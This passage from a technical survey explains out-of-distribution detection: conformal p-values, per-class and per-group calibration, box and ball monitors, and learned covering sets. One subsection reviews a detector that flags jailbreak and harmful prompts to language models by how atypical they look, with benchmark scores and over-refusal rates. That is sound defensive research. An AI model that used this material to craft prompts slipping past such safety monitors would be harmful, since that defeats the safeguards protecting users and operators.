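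### Making the guarantee hold for most calibration sets

A developer who will only use one threshold can correct for this by moving it. With n = 999, setting the boundary at the 959th score instead of the 950th keeps the false alarm rate at or below 5% for more than 90% of calibration sets. The average false alarm rate falls to 4.1%, so the test will catch somewhat fewer outliers.

Bates and colleagues construct p-values with a stronger property, which they call calibration-conditional validity. With probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the calibration set, flagging every input with a p-value of at most t gives a false alarm rate of at most t, for all t at once. The developer can then choose the threshold after seeing the data, or use several.

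The construction again relies on uniform random numbers. When a test flags ordinary p-values up to i/(n + 1), its false alarm rate has the same distribution as U₍ᵢ₎, the i-th smallest of n uniform numbers. So the method chooses limits b₁ ≤ … ≤ bₙ such that

P(U₍₁₎ ≤ b₁, …, U₍ₙ₎ ≤ bₙ) ≥ 1 − δ,

and it replaces each ordinary p-value i/(n + 1) with bᵢ. Whenever all the limits hold, which happens for at least a share 1 − δ of calibration sets, every corrected p-value is large enough to be valid.

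Many sequences of limits satisfy this condition, and the choice affects power. A standard band of constant width would turn the smallest p-value with n = 1,000 and δ = 0.1 from 0.001 into about 0.04. Outlier detection depends on small p-values, so Bates and colleagues prefer limits that stay tight there:

- **The Simes correction** has a closed formula. In the same case it turns 0.001 into 0.0046 and 0.025 into 0.038. A nominal 5% test then flags only inputs whose ordinary p-value is at most 3.3%. More data helps only up to a point, since the effective level never rises above about 3.75% even with unlimited calibration data.
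- **The asymptotic correction** approaches the full 5% as n grows, but its guarantee is only approximate for any finite n.
- **The Monte Carlo correction** takes the smaller of the other two limits at each p-value, then uses simulation to adjust them until the guarantee holds for the actual n.

The loss of power depends on how many outliers lie near the boundary. Bates and colleagues tested the Monte Carlo correction on seven datasets, screening many inputs at once and aiming to keep false alarms to at most 20% of all alarms. Power fell from 98.1% to 98.0% on the space shuttle data, from 67.9% to 61.1% on credit card fraud, and from 41.7% to 9.6% on handwritten digits. Novello and colleagues use the same kind of correction to make benchmark estimates of AUROC and FPR95 more conservative.

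### What calibration leaves uncontrolled

Calibration does not control the miss rate. A detector that used random numbers as scores, calibrated at 5%, would flag 5% of ID inputs, as intended, but miss 95% of OOD inputs.

The guarantee also doesn't apply to each class separately. With 100 equally common classes, a detector could flag every image of one class and 4% of the images in the others, and its overall false alarm rate would still be about 5%. In practice, a rare class may matter most. *Predicted Class Correction* (2026), which concerns label sets, argues that improving the score won't fix this because it changes the scores of all classes together. Equalizing coverage requires adjusting the threshold separately for each class.

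The usual solution is to give each group its own calibration set and compute p-values within it. The rank proof then applies to each group, provided that its calibration and test inputs are exchangeable. This equalizes false alarm rates across groups, but detection rates can still differ. *Catching Disguised Transients with ASTRANet* (2026) calibrated an anomaly detector for astronomical spectra within each predicted class. At a false alarm level of 2.5%, the detector caught 91.9% of the rare objects assigned to cataclysmic variables (binary stars that flare up) and all of those assigned to other classes.

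### Why one calibration set leaves the ranking alone

If all inputs share the same score function and calibration set, an input's p-value depends only on its score, and a higher score never gives a higher p-value. Calibration can therefore tie inputs that had different scores, but it can't reverse their order. AUROC depends only on this order, so calibration changes it only by creating ties, each of which counts as half a correctly ordered pair.

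Two images tie, meaning they get the same p-value, when their scores fall in the same gap between neighboring calibration scores. In the first worked example, ten ID and ten OOD images gave an AUROC of 89%. Suppose the calibration set has four images, with scores of 10, 20, 30 and 40. The OOD score of 19 is higher than the ID scores of 11, 14 and 17, but all four now have a p-value of 4/5. Counting every tie as half a correctly ranked pair lowers the AUROC to 84%.

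The effect shrinks quickly with more calibration data. For continuous scores and n calibration inputs, a random ID score falls in the same gap as a given OOD score with probability at most 2/(n + 1), averaged over calibration sets. Each such tie changes the pair's contribution to AUROC by one half, so the expected change in AUROC is at most 1/(n + 1). With 999 calibration inputs, that is at most 0.1 percentage points.

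Coarse scores cause a different problem, because calibration can't separate inputs with the same score. Bista and colleagues asked GPT-4o, a language model from 2024, to rate how likely emails were to be phishing, and it returned only ten distinct values. A test calibrated on 2,000 legitimate emails to allow at most 1% false alarms had to put its threshold between two of those values. It flagged 0.1% of legitimate emails and caught only 56.4% of phishing and spam. A looser threshold caught 88.7% but flagged 1.5% of legitimate emails. Averaging three randomized answers per email gave a finer score, with 105 distinct values, which let the calibrated test catch 73.2% with 0.5% false alarms.

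### Calibrating groups separately can change it

With a separate calibration set for each group, the p-value depends on both the score and the group. Two inputs from different groups can then rank in one order by score and the opposite order by p-value, so AUROC can rise or fall by a lot.

*Box-conditional Hypothesis Testing for Out-of-Distribution Object Detection* (Lee, Park and Kang, 2026) illustrates this with boxes that a vision system has drawn around objects. Half the boxes are small and half are large. ID scores are normal with mean 10 for small boxes and 0 for large ones, OOD scores are 2 higher for each size, and every standard deviation is 1. A threshold that accepts 95% of all ID boxes flags 10% of small ID boxes and practically none of the large ones. It also misses nearly every large OOD box, since these score around 2 while small ID boxes score around 10.

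For a general formula, let πg be the share of ID boxes in group g, ρh the share of OOD boxes in group h, and A(g, h) the probability that an OOD box from h scores higher than an ID box from g. Then

AUROC with one calibration set = Σg Σh πg ρh A(g, h),

AUROC with one calibration set per group = Σh ρh A(h, h).

The difference comes entirely from pairs whose members are in different groups. In the example, A is 92.1% within each size, about 0% for large OOD boxes against small ID boxes, and about 100% for small OOD boxes against large ID boxes. The average over the four size combinations is 71.1%. Calibrating by size raises A to the within-group value of 92.1% and lowers FPR95 from 61.8% to 36.1%.

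Lee and colleagues tested this with two object detectors, Faster R-CNN and Deformable DETR, trained on either PASCAL-VOC (everyday photographs) or BDD100K (driving scenes). The OOD boxes came from two other collections, from images that contained no object of a training class. The score was a Mahalanobis distance from the network's features inside the box to the nearest class average. They grouped boxes by four size levels and by whether the box touched the image edge. The table compares calibration sets using the same score, with AUROC and FPR95 averaged over the two OOD collections.

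| Detector and ID data | Calibration set | AUROC | FPR95 | False alarm rates across groups, 5% target |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Faster R-CNN, PASCAL-VOC | All boxes | 74.2% | 80.2% | 0.05% to 20.1% |
| | Same size and edge contact | 91.8% | 41.1% | 0.8% to 7.4% |
| Faster R-CNN, BDD100K | All boxes | 94.4% | 38.8% | 0.0% to 36.6% |
| | Same size and edge contact | 95.9% | 22.0% | 2.6% to 5.3% |
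| Deformable DETR, PASCAL-VOC | All boxes | 80.5% | 75.4% | 0.2% to 15.3% |
| | Same size and edge contact | 92.5% | 38.0% | 3.7% to 4.8% |
| Deformable DETR, BDD100K | All boxes | 95.8% | 24.6% | 2.0% to 19.7% |
| | Same size and edge contact | 94.8% | 25.5% | 3.4% to 7.9% |

False alarm rates became more even in all four cases. AUROC rose in three and fell in the fourth, Deformable DETR on BDD100K. There, only 2.7% of ID boxes touched the edge of the image, compared with about a third of OOD boxes. Boxes at the edge had higher scores whether they were ID or OOD, so with a single calibration set, touching the edge counted as evidence that an object was unfamiliar. AUROC fell because calibrating within groups removed that evidence.

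It is debatable whether the evidence was worth keeping, because the difference in edge contact may well be an accident of how the benchmark combines collections. If so, a deployed system couldn't rely on it. For any grouping, separate calibration removes differences between groups, which improves AUROC when those differences obscure the OOD inputs and lowers it when they help to identify them.

The reference boxes came from images used to train the detectors, so exchangeability was doubtful. Lee and colleagues therefore compared the false alarm rates on new ID images with the range the Beta law gives for each group's calibration set. They used their full method, which also corrects for size within each group. Across 31 groups and three levels (1%, 5% and 10%), 23 of the 93 false alarm rates were below their 95% range and none were above it, so the boundaries were somewhat too loose in places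 but not too tight. Splitting the data also left two of the smallest groups with only 68 and 97 reference boxes, too few for a 1% test to flag anything.

### A less conclusive test with one calibration set per class

In *Geometrically Constrained Outlier Synthesis*, Karzanov and Detyniecki (2026) applied p-values to classifiers trained with artificial outliers. Their main experiments use the energy score, a single number computed from a network's logits, but in an appendix they give each class its own calibration scores and compute a p-value for the test image against every class. The largest of these is the image's overall p-value, so the test flags an image only if it looks unusual for every class. The test is valid for each class because the overall p-value is never smaller than the one for the image's true class.

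They compared the two approaches on four datasets. The OOD images were digits in the wrong colors, retinal photographs showing other diseases, unfamiliar dog breeds and defective industrial parts. These are the AUROCs for their main training method:

| Dataset | Training images | Energy score | Class-wise p-values |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Colored MNIST (digits) | 60,000 | 99.5% | 76.0% |
| Retinopathy | 28,086 | 79.2% | 31.1% |
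| Stanford Dogs | 1,394 | 99.6% | 2.4% |
| MVTec (industrial parts) | 1,319 | 95.6% | 70.6% |

With two other training losses, the p-values did better than the energy score on Colored MNIST, by 5.5 and 3.3 points. Some of that may be chance, since five repeat runs of the main method on this dataset had a standard deviation of 3.0 points. On Stanford Dogs, the p-values gave an AUROC of exactly 50.0% with both losses, while the energy score gave more than 97%.

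Karzanov and Detyniecki suggest that the dog and industrial datasets were too small. Colored MNIST had about 600 calibration images per class. Holding out the same proportion of the dog images would give about 14 per breed. The smallest possible p-value would then be 1/15, or 6.7%, so a test at the 5% level could never flag anything.

Small calibration sets may explain the AUROCs of 50.0%, but not the one of 2.4%. They produce coarse p-values, which create ties and move AUROC toward 50%. An AUROC of 2.4% means that the p-values put almost every pair of in-distribution and out-of-distribution inputs in the wrong order. The retinopathy result is also well below 50%, even though that dataset has 28,086 training images in only five classes. If the p-values were based on the energy score, which is the same for every class, no class's p-value could rise as the score rose. Neither could the largest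 p-value, so the order could not reverse.

A problem with the score itself seems more likely. Karzanov and Detyniecki define the energy with a minus sign for ordinary detection, but for training they define a closely related score without the minus sign. Using the wrong sign would turn an AUROC of 97.6% into 2.4%, though the published results don't show whether this happened.

The results of exactly 50.0% suggest that nearly every dog photograph had the same p-value. Reusing the calibration data could cause this. During training, the method fits each class's mean and directions of variation to a set of calibration images and then scores those same images. If the final calibration did the same, with about 14 images per breed and 128-dimensional embeddings, almost any new photograph would score higher than all the calibration images, whether or not its breed was familiar.

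The appendix is therefore weak evidence about conformal calibration. Its comparison changed the calibration sets, the way of combining classes and possibly the score, so it can't show which change caused the losses. Lee and colleagues' comparison is more informative because they held the score fixed.

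## Using many regions: one per class, cluster or training example

If the ID embeddings form separate clusters, a single ball, ellipsoid or convex hull that holds them also holds the gaps between them.

Suppose half of the ID embeddings are normal around −5 and half around 5, each with standard deviation 1. The shortest interval that holds 95% of them runs from −6.64 to 6.64, so it includes 0, which is five standard deviations from the center of either cluster. Because 0 is also the overall average, a detector that scores inputs by their distance from the average gives an embedding there the lowest possible score. A pair of intervals, from −6.96 to −3.04 and from 3.04 to 6.96, also holds 95% of ID embeddings, with a total length of 7.84 instead of 13.29. If outliers are normal around 0 with standard deviation 1, a detector that flags embeddings outside the single interval misses practically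 all of them, while one that uses the pair misses 0.2%.

Classifiers tend to produce roughly one cluster per class. A designer can fit one region to each class, split each class into several clusters and fit a region to each, or put a small region around every training example.

### One calibrated region per class

Hechtlinger, Póczos and Wasserman (2018), in *Cautious Deep Learning*, estimate a separate density pₖ for the embeddings of each class k. They then use held-out examples of that class to choose a threshold tₖ that a share 1 − αₖ of the class should exceed. The label set for an input x is

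C(x) = {k : pₖ(x) ≥ tₖ}.

An image gets a label for every class it fits. If it fits none, it gets the empty set, which is interpreted as "I don't know". If all classes use the same α, flagging empty sets is equivalent to flagging inputs whose largest class-wise p-value is too small.

Label sets based on a classifier's probabilities can also be empty, but this happens for ambiguous images, which should get many labels. The probabilities add up to one, so they all fall below a common threshold only when they are spread evenly over the classes.

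The false alarm rate depends on the class-wise levels. An input from class k triggers an alarm only if it is outside its own region and every other region too, so

P(alarm | class k) ≤ αₖ, and the overall false alarm rate ≤ Σₖ πₖ αₖ,

where πₖ is the share of ID inputs from class k. Suppose one class makes up 90% of inputs and has a level of 2%, and another makes up 10% and has a level of 10%. The false alarm rate is then at most 2.8%. If the classes become equally common, the limit rises to 6%, but no mixture of the two can push it above 10%.

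The actual rate of empty sets can be well below the limit when regions overlap. With α = 50% on ImageNet's 1,000 classes, about half of the images should fall outside their own class's region, but Hechtlinger and colleagues found that only 25.2% of images got an empty set. The rest of that half fell inside the region of a wrong class. On photographs of faces with two classes, male and female, the share of empty sets was close to α.

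Using many regions can let more outliers through, because an outlier passes if it falls inside any one of them. The detector's miss rate can be as high as the sum of the regions' separate miss rates. For example, if each of 100 regions accepts a different 0.5% of outliers, the detector misses half of all outliers.

For the ImageNet test, Hechtlinger and colleagues fitted 1,000 kernel density estimates to embeddings with 2,048 dimensions. Density can't be estimated accurately in that many dimensions, but they point out that the method only needs the estimate to rank inputs roughly correctly. At α = 1%, all 100 random-noise images got the empty set. Noise is an easy case, though, and the other examples needed a much higher α. Eleven abstract paintings by Jackson Pollock all got the empty set at α = 50%, but so did a quarter of ordinary ImageNet photographs. A photograph of a boxing match, which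 isn't an ImageNet class, got the empty set only at α = 55%.

### Using other classes and unlabeled inputs

Fitting each class separately makes it easy to add or remove a class, but it ignores what distinguishes the classes from each other. Guan and Tibshirani (2019), in *Prediction and outlier detection in classification problems*, treat this as a choice of what to minimize. They look for label sets that keep the required coverage in every class and minimize

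∫ |C(x)| μ(x) dx,

where |C(x)| is the number of labels and μ sets how much each part of the space counts. The solution accepts class k where the ratio fₖ(x)/μ(x) is high, with fₖ as the density of class k. There are three natural choices of μ:

- A constant μ gives the density regions above, which are the smallest by volume.
- Setting μ to the density of the training data gives a classifier's probabilities, up to a constant, which don't register that an input is far from all the data.
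- Setting μ to the density of the incoming data gives their method, BCOPS (balanced and conformal optimized prediction sets).

BCOPS trains an ordinary classifier for each class instead of estimating these densities. The classifier learns to separate that class's examples from a batch of unlabeled incoming inputs, and its output is then calibrated on other examples of the class. BCOPS thus applies to each class the idea of Blanchard and colleagues, who learned the best test from unlabeled data.

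Guan and Tibshirani compared the three choices on simulated data with ten dimensions. The two classes differed only in the first dimension and the outliers stood out only in the second. All three methods had coverage of 94% to 97% in both classes, but they flagged very different shares of the outliers:

| Choice of μ | Outliers with an empty set | Known inputs given exactly the right label |
| --- | --- | --- |
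| Constant (density regions) | 46% | 57% |
| Training data (classifier ratio) | 20% | 94% |
| Incoming data (BCOPS) | 84% | 95% |

They also trained on the handwritten digits 0 to 5 and tested on all ten digits. BCOPS was again best at rejecting the unseen digits. The density regions, although the smallest by volume, came last this time, behind the classifier ratio, because the features that separate the known digits also helped detect the new ones.

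BCOPS needs a batch of incoming data that already contains outliers. In the simulation they made up a third of the batch, far more than most deployed systems would see. The batch can also be used to estimate the miss rate without labels. Suppose 1,000 inputs arrive, an estimated 900 of them come from known classes, and 5% of known inputs normally get an empty set. That accounts for 45 empty sets. If 120 inputs get one, the other 75 must be outliers, so the test caught about 75 of the estimated 100 outliers. The estimate of 900 assumes that outliers never fall in the densest part of a known class.

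All class-wise methods need enough held-out examples in every class. A 5% test needs at least 19 examples per class, which is 19,000 for ImageNet, and a stable false alarm rate needs far more. For ordinary label sets, *Class-Conditional Conformal Prediction with Many Classes* (2023) groups similar classes and calibrates each group as a whole, which often gives more even coverage when examples are scarce. Grouping could also work for empty-set alarms, but the guarantee would then apply to the group and not to each class in it.

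### Boxes around clusters

A class may itself contain several clusters, such as photographs of the same animal on land and in water. Henzinger, Lukina and Schilling (2019), in *Outside the Box*, handle this with boxes. A box is a range of allowed values for every neuron in a layer. Their monitor works as follows:

1. Run the network on its training data and collect the layer's outputs for the correctly classified examples of each class.
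2. Divide each class's outputs into clusters with k-means, adding clusters until another one brings little improvement.
3. For each cluster, record the lowest and highest value of every neuron. These are the sides of the box.
4. Optionally, enlarge every box by a fixed percentage.
5. For a new input, let the network predict a class, then accept the input if its output lies inside any box of that class.

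A monitor can also watch several layers and accept an input only if every layer does.

Wu, Falcone and Bensalem (2021), in *Customizable Reference Runtime Monitoring of Neural Networks using Resolution Boxes*, illustrate the benefit of clustering with five points in two groups. In the group of three, the first coordinate ranges from 0.1 to 0.2 and the second from 0.5 to 1. In the group of two, the first ranges from 0.6 to 1 and the second from 0.2 to 0.3. One box around all five points has an area of 0.72, while separate boxes for the two groups have a total area of 0.09. The point (0.5, 0.6) is inside the single box but outside both smaller ones.

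Unlike the class-wise regions, these boxes aren't calibrated, and a box, like a convex hull, always contains the examples used to build it. For a single box, there is a simple bound on the false alarm rate for new inputs. A fresh input from the same source sets a new minimum or maximum for a given neuron with probability at most 2/(n + 1), where n is the number of examples in the box. With d neurons, it falls outside the box with probability at most

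2d/(n + 1).

With 1,000 examples and a layer of 40 neurons, the chance that a new example from the same distribution falls outside the box is at most 8%. In 512 dimensions, 20,479 examples are always enough to lower this bound to 5%, whereas a convex hull needs at least 10,259 to have any chance of 95% coverage. Clustering weakens the bound because each box then has fewer examples, and because the examples determine the clusters.

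Enlarging the boxes reduces false alarms. In a test with five known and five unknown digits, Henzinger and colleagues eliminated them by enlarging the boxes by about 9%. They also computed, for each input, the smallest enlargement that would include it. This is a score in the sense of Gupta and colleagues, so a developer could calibrate it with held-out data.

A detector that checks only the predicted class's boxes will flag an outlier that resembles one class but gets another class's label. It may also raise a false alarm on a familiar input that the network misclassifies, even if the input lies well inside its own class's box. Calibrating the boxes at level αₖ would therefore guarantee only that the false alarm rate for class k is at most αₖ plus the network's error rate on that class.

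### How boxes compared with other monitors

Henzinger and colleagues trained networks on some of the classes in four image collections and treated the remaining classes as novel. They compared boxes with several alternatives:

- **Softmax thresholds** of 0.9 and 0.99 did poorly when the network knew only a few classes.
- **A Boolean monitor**, which records only whether each neuron is on or off, took 48 seconds to build and 17 seconds to check 10,000 digits in one layer. Boxes took 8 and 2 seconds for four layers. The Boolean monitor ran out of memory on a layer of 84 neurons.
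- **Balls** were too coarse to be useful, which the researchers attribute to neurons having different ranges while a ball has the same radius in every direction.
- **Octagons**, which are boxes with extra limits on every pair of neurons, flagged fewer novelties and raised more false alarms than boxes in four layers. They took 121 seconds, compared with 2 for the boxes.

The last comparison favors the boxes because the octagons were used on only one layer. In the same layer, an octagon lies inside the corresponding box, so it flags everything the box does and possibly more. The comparison with balls covered only handwritten digits and didn't set the false alarm rates equal, so the difference may simply come from using looser balls. The results are also hard to translate into miss rates for OOD inputs because, as Wu and colleagues point out, the original study counted misclassified familiar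 images as novelties too.

Wu and colleagues tested similar monitors on a digit classifier, using 10,000 digits and 10,000 pictures of clothing. The monitors raised few false alarms but missed many of the clothing pictures. Dividing the classes into more clusters reduced the misses, and for most classes it added no false alarms until the clusters became very small, so the original boxes were larger than necessary. Clusters can be too small, since a cluster with one example produces a box that accepts only that example. The researchers also built boxes around misclassified training examples. The monitor labels an input "uncertain" if it falls inside both kinds of box.

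A box also can't represent relationships between neurons. Cheng, Luttenberger and Yan (2023), in *Runtime Monitoring DNN-based Perception (via the Lens of Formal Methods)*, describe two neurons whose values normally rise and fall together. An ellipsoid would reject an input that makes one value high and the other low, but a box accepts it because each value is within its range.

A basic box monitor only accepts or rejects an input, which makes it hard to compare with other detectors. Azeem, Grobelna and colleagues (2024), in *Monitizer*, left the box monitor out of their AUROC comparison because it had no single threshold to vary. Yahiaoui, Daniel and colleagues (2026), in *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection*, solve this by counting how many of an input's values fall outside a box's ranges. The score is the lowest count over the predicted class's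 boxes. They also form clusters using the share of positions at which each image filter is active, then build the boxes from a richer set of values taken from several layers, which avoids clustering in a very high-dimensional space. But every input inside a box still scores zero, so the method can't rank those inputs, and lowering the threshold can't catch any outliers among them.

### Balls around individual examples

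The finest division gives each reference example its own region. Ganguly, Morningstar and colleagues (2024), in *Forte*, draw a ball around each of m reference embeddings x₁, …, xₘ. The radius rᵢ is the distance from xᵢ to its k-th nearest neighbor among the other reference embeddings, so balls are small where examples are dense and large where they are sparse. For a test embedding y, let R(y) be the distance to its k-th nearest neighbor among the *other test inputs*. Forte then computes four numbers:

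- **Precision** is 1 if y lies inside at least one reference ball, and 0 otherwise.
- **Density** is the number of reference balls that contain y, divided by km.
- **Recall** is the share of reference embeddings within distance R(y) of y.
- **Per-point coverage** is 1 if the nearest reference embedding is closer than R(y), and 0 otherwise. It is unrelated to the coverage of a covering set.

Precision tests whether an input lies in the union of balls, but a single stray reference example gets a huge ball, so the test accepts a large empty area. Density partly corrects for this, since an input in that area lies inside only one ball. Apart from ties, precision records only whether density is above zero, and per-point coverage records only whether recall is above zero.

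Precision and density depend only on y and the reference data, while recall and per-point coverage also depend on the other test inputs. Let k = 1 and let the reference embeddings be 0, 1, 2, 10 and 11, so that every ball has radius 1. A test input at 6 is outside every ball, so its precision and density are both zero. If the other test inputs are 0.5 and 10.5, the nearest is 4.5 away, so R(6) = 4.5. Two reference embeddings, 2 and 10, lie within that distance, so recall is 2/5 and per-point coverage is 1. If another outlier is added at 6.1, R(6) shrinks to 0.1 and both numbers drop to zero, so the input at 6 looks much more anomalous only because another outlier is near it.

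Ganguly and colleagues acknowledge that recall and coverage make Forte a two-sample test, which compares a batch of inputs with the reference data. They argue that this is usually not a problem because deployed systems and benchmarks also draw from a mixture of ID and OOD inputs. But recall and coverage help most when thousands of similar outliers arrive at once, as they often do in benchmarks, and help less with detecting a single outlier in a stream of ordinary inputs.

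Per-point coverage also depends on the size of the batch. It is 0 if the k nearest neighbors of y, among reference and test inputs together, are all test inputs, and 1 otherwise. For an ID input in a batch of n inputs from the same source as the m reference inputs, the probability of a 0 is roughly (n/(n + m))ᵏ. With k = 5 and equal numbers of reference and test inputs, about 97% of ID inputs get a 1. With ten times as many test inputs as reference inputs, about 38% do. A threshold set on one batch size can therefore fail badly on another. Outliers in the batch also change the scores of ID inputs, so the usual conformal guarantee doesn't carry over from a clean calibration set to a mixed batch.

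### Forte's results on images

Forte computes 12 numbers per image from the embeddings of three pretrained image models (CLIP, ViT-MSN and DINOv2). It divides the ID data into thirds. One third is the reference set, another serves as test data to learn the typical values of the 12 numbers for ID images, and the last is for evaluation. A one-class SVM, a kernel density estimate or a mixture of normal distributions then scores how unusual an image's 12 numbers are.

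With ImageNet as the familiar data, the most informative comparison is with a detector that also uses DINOv2 but scores images by their largest logit. These are the AUROCs:

| OOD images | DINOv2 with largest logit | Forte with a normal mixture |
| --- | --- | --- |
| iNaturalist (plants and animals) | 98.4% | 99.7% |
| Textures | 91.8% | 98.0% |
| OpenImage-O (varied objects) | 95.6% | 96.7% |
| NINCO (checked to contain no ImageNet class) | 88.4% | 98.3% |
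| SSB-hard (classes close to ImageNet's) | 77.3% | 95.0% |

The gain is largest on the two hardest collections. It doesn't come from the balls alone, because Forte also uses two extra image models and has access to the test batch. In a separate test, where Forte had to distinguish one group of vehicles from another, its AUROC was between 82.6% and 88.8% with one image model and 91.2% with all three.

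Forte reached 97.6% with CIFAR-10 as the familiar data and CIFAR-100 as the OOD data, compared with 56.9% for the best of five detectors based on generative models. Those detectors modeled pixels and had no pretrained embeddings, so the embeddings probably account for much of the gap.

A test on artificial photographs of golden retrievers comes closer to isolating the effect of the four numbers. As a baseline, Ganguly and colleagues fitted the same kinds of density model directly to CLIP embeddings. On images generated from the breed's name, the baseline had an AUROC of 75.7% and Forte had 98.3%. When the generator only slightly altered real photographs, the baseline's AUROC fell to 61.2% and Forte's to 68.3%.

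Forte also detects changes in the appearance of familiar classes. Its AUROC was 93.6% on drawings and other renditions of ImageNet objects and 82.3% on corrupted ImageNet photographs. A user who wants alarms only for new classes would count many of these detections as mistakes.

### Atypical prompts and harmful prompts

Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues (2026), in *Trust The Typical*, compute the same four numbers for prompts given to language models. They reason that attackers must depart from ordinary language to get around a model's safeguards. If so, a detector built only from safe prompts could catch new kinds of attack.

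Their reference data are about 40,000 safe prompts from Alpaca, Dolly and OpenAssistant, three public collections of instructions for language models. Three text-embedding models again give 12 numbers per prompt. The baselines include classifiers trained to recognize harmful text, commercial moderation services, and OOD detectors adapted to text embeddings.

They report the share of safe prompts flagged when the threshold catches 95% of harmful ones. This false alarm rate differs from the FPR95 defined earlier. The table shows their one-class SVM version next to two of the stronger baselines, Perspective API (a toxicity-scoring service) and PolyGuard (a safety classifier).

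| Harmful text | AUROC | False alarms | Baseline | AUROC | False alarms |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OffensEval (offensive posts) | 99.4% | 2.0% | Perspective API | 92.1% | 51.7% |
| Davidson (hate speech) | 99.1% | 3.5% | Perspective API | 97.9% | 10.7% |
| Civil Comments (toxic comments) | 96.8% | 17.2% | Perspective API | 97.1% | 14.1% |
| AdvBench (harmful requests) | 95.8% | 17.3% | PolyGuard | 86.7% | 66.5% |
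| JailbreakBench (harmful requests) | 86.2% | 45.4% | PolyGuard | 79.0% | 72.0% |
| HarmBench (harmful requests) | 81.0% | 58.5% | PolyGuard | 86.0% | 64.5% |
| BeaverTails (harmful questions) | 60.8% | 87.6% | PolyGuard | 80.7% | 72.7% |
| XSTest (requests with subtle differences in safety) | 58.0% | 87.6% | PolyGuard | 80.1% | 87.1% |

Ganguly and colleagues describe the OffensEval result as a 37-fold reduction in false alarms relative to the best baseline, the classifier DuoGuard (75.2%). Relative to Perspective API, the reduction is about 26-fold on OffensEval and threefold on Davidson, but Perspective API does better on Civil Comments.

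The table also casts doubt on the premise that harmful prompts are atypical. The detector does best on social media posts and reader comments, but the safe prompts are instructions, so a friendly tweet might look as atypical as an offensive one. A polite request for help with something dangerous may be a typical prompt. On BeaverTails and XSTest, where harmful text is closer in form to an ordinary request, the AUROC is only modestly better than chance.

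The multilingual results have a similar problem, because the safe examples in the evaluation came from the English collection. A detector that flagged all German text would therefore score well on toxic German prompts. The AUROC stayed between 97.7% and 98.2% on toxic prompts in 14 languages, even with English reference prompts, and Ganguly and colleagues take this as evidence that harm has the same geometric signature in every language. Testing this claim would require harmless prompts in each language.

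The evidence is better on OR-Bench, a collection of harmless prompts that sound harmful, built to expose excessive refusals. The version with a normal mixture flagged 22.2% of the safe prompts, compared with 43.5% for DuoGuard and 14.8% for the classifier LlamaGuard. So the detector doesn't treat every unusual prompt as harmful, but a classifier trained on examples of harm can still distinguish safe prompts from harmful ones more accurately.

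It is also unclear how much of the performance requires many regions. In a preliminary test with 10,000 safe and 2,000 toxic texts, scoring each text by its distance from the average safe embedding, which treats the safe region as a single ball, gave an AUROC of 73.3%. Replacing the ball with a single ellipsoid raised the AUROC to 94.4%.

### Memory, query cost and examples

Suppose a detector has 50,000 training images in 100 classes, and each image is embedded as 512 numbers. The table compares the kernel densities used by Hechtlinger and colleagues, three boxes per class, and one ball per image.

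| Regions | Numbers stored | Work for each new input | Examples needed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kernel density per class | About 26 million | Up to 50,000 distances | At least 19 held out per class for a 5% test |
| Three boxes per class | About 307,000 | 3,072 comparisons | Grows with the number of neurons; 20,479 per box guarantee 95% average coverage in 512 dimensions |
| One ball per image | About 26 million | 50,000 distances, plus distances to the other test inputs for recall and per-point coverage | Enough to represent every kind of familiar input |

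Boxes need by far the fewest computing resources, and their size doesn't depend on the number of training examples. A developer can add an example by widening a few ranges. Class-wise regions would need only slightly more resources with a ball or an ellipsoid in place of the kernel density, but each class would then need to form a single compact cluster. BCOPS needs the most retraining, because it has to train new classifiers whenever the incoming data change.

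The computation the balls require can be manageable on modern hardware. Ganguly and colleagues built their detector into vLLM, a program that runs language models. Checking the output every 20 tokens (word fragments) slowed generation by 1.5% with 500 prompts and by 6% with 5,000. The detector reached an AUROC of about 90% with 1,000 safe examples. A service with more varied users would probably need more examples, because any legitimate kind of request missing from the reference set looks like an attack.

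## Learning the region's shape from similar and dissimilar pairs

Most of the regions described so far get their shape from ID embeddings alone. Alkhatib and Tay instead learn the shape from examples of what should fall inside the region and what should fall outside. They start with a trained network and take one image as the anchor. A positive is an image meant to resemble the anchor, such as an altered copy of it or another image with the same label. A negative is an image meant to differ from it. The covering set surrounds the anchor's embedding Z rather than the whole cloud of ID embeddings, and the aim is to

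maximize P(Z_neg outside the set) subject to P(Z_pos inside the set) ≥ 1 − α.

All anchors share one shape and one threshold, so their sets differ only in location. Coverage is therefore an average over anchors. A set with 95% coverage could contain 99% of the positives for half of the anchors and 91% for the other half.

Centering the set on an anchor makes the set larger when the positives are other members of the same class. If the class's embeddings are normal with covariance Σ, the difference between two of them has covariance 2Σ. A ball around a member must then be √2 times as wide as a ball around the class average to hold the same share of the class, which in 512 dimensions multiplies the volume by about 10⁷⁷. However, a designer who uses altered copies as positives doesn't need class labels.

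### Two families of shapes

The single-norm set is

{z : ‖M(Z − z)‖ₚ ≤ t}, where ‖v‖ₚ = (Σ |vⱼ|ᵖ)^(1/p).

The matrix M stretches the space, and training adjusts both M and the exponent p. With p = 2, the set is a ball if M is the identity and an ellipsoid otherwise. Very large exponents give nearly a box, and exponents below 1 give a star with inward-curving sides. In two dimensions with p = 0.5, t = 1 and no stretching, the set contains a point that differs from the anchor by 0.9 in one coordinate, but not one that differs by 0.3 in both. A star could suit positives that differ from their anchors in only a few coordinates.

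Braun, Aolaritei and colleagues (2025), in *Minimum Volume Conformal Sets for Multivariate Regression*, developed these sets for predicting several numbers at once. Like Alkhatib and Tay, they write M as AAᵀ, which lets an optimizer change A freely without giving M negative eigenvalues.

Their second family, the generalized hyper-ball, has a scale mⱼ and an exponent pⱼ for each dimension:

{z : Σⱼ mⱼ^pⱼ |Zⱼ − zⱼ|^pⱼ ≤ t}.

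Its volume is

t^(Σ 1/pⱼ) / Π mⱼ × 2ᵈ Π Γ(1 + 1/pⱼ) / Γ(1 + Σ 1/pⱼ),

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial to fractions. In two dimensions, with both exponents equal to 2, both scales equal to 1 and t = r², this gives the familiar πr². Rabiei and Saleeby (2018), in *On The Concentration Of Mass In Generalized Unit Balls*, attribute the formula to the mathematician Dirichlet. They also prove that the set is not convex if any exponent is below 1, although the straight line from the center to any point in the set always stays inside.

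In 512 dimensions, the generalized set has 1,024 learned parameters, while A alone has 262,144. Computing one distance takes on the order of d operations for the generalized set and d² for the single-norm set. But the generalized set can't tilt, so when every exponent equals 2, it can only be an ellipsoid whose axes line up with the coordinate axes.

### How training works

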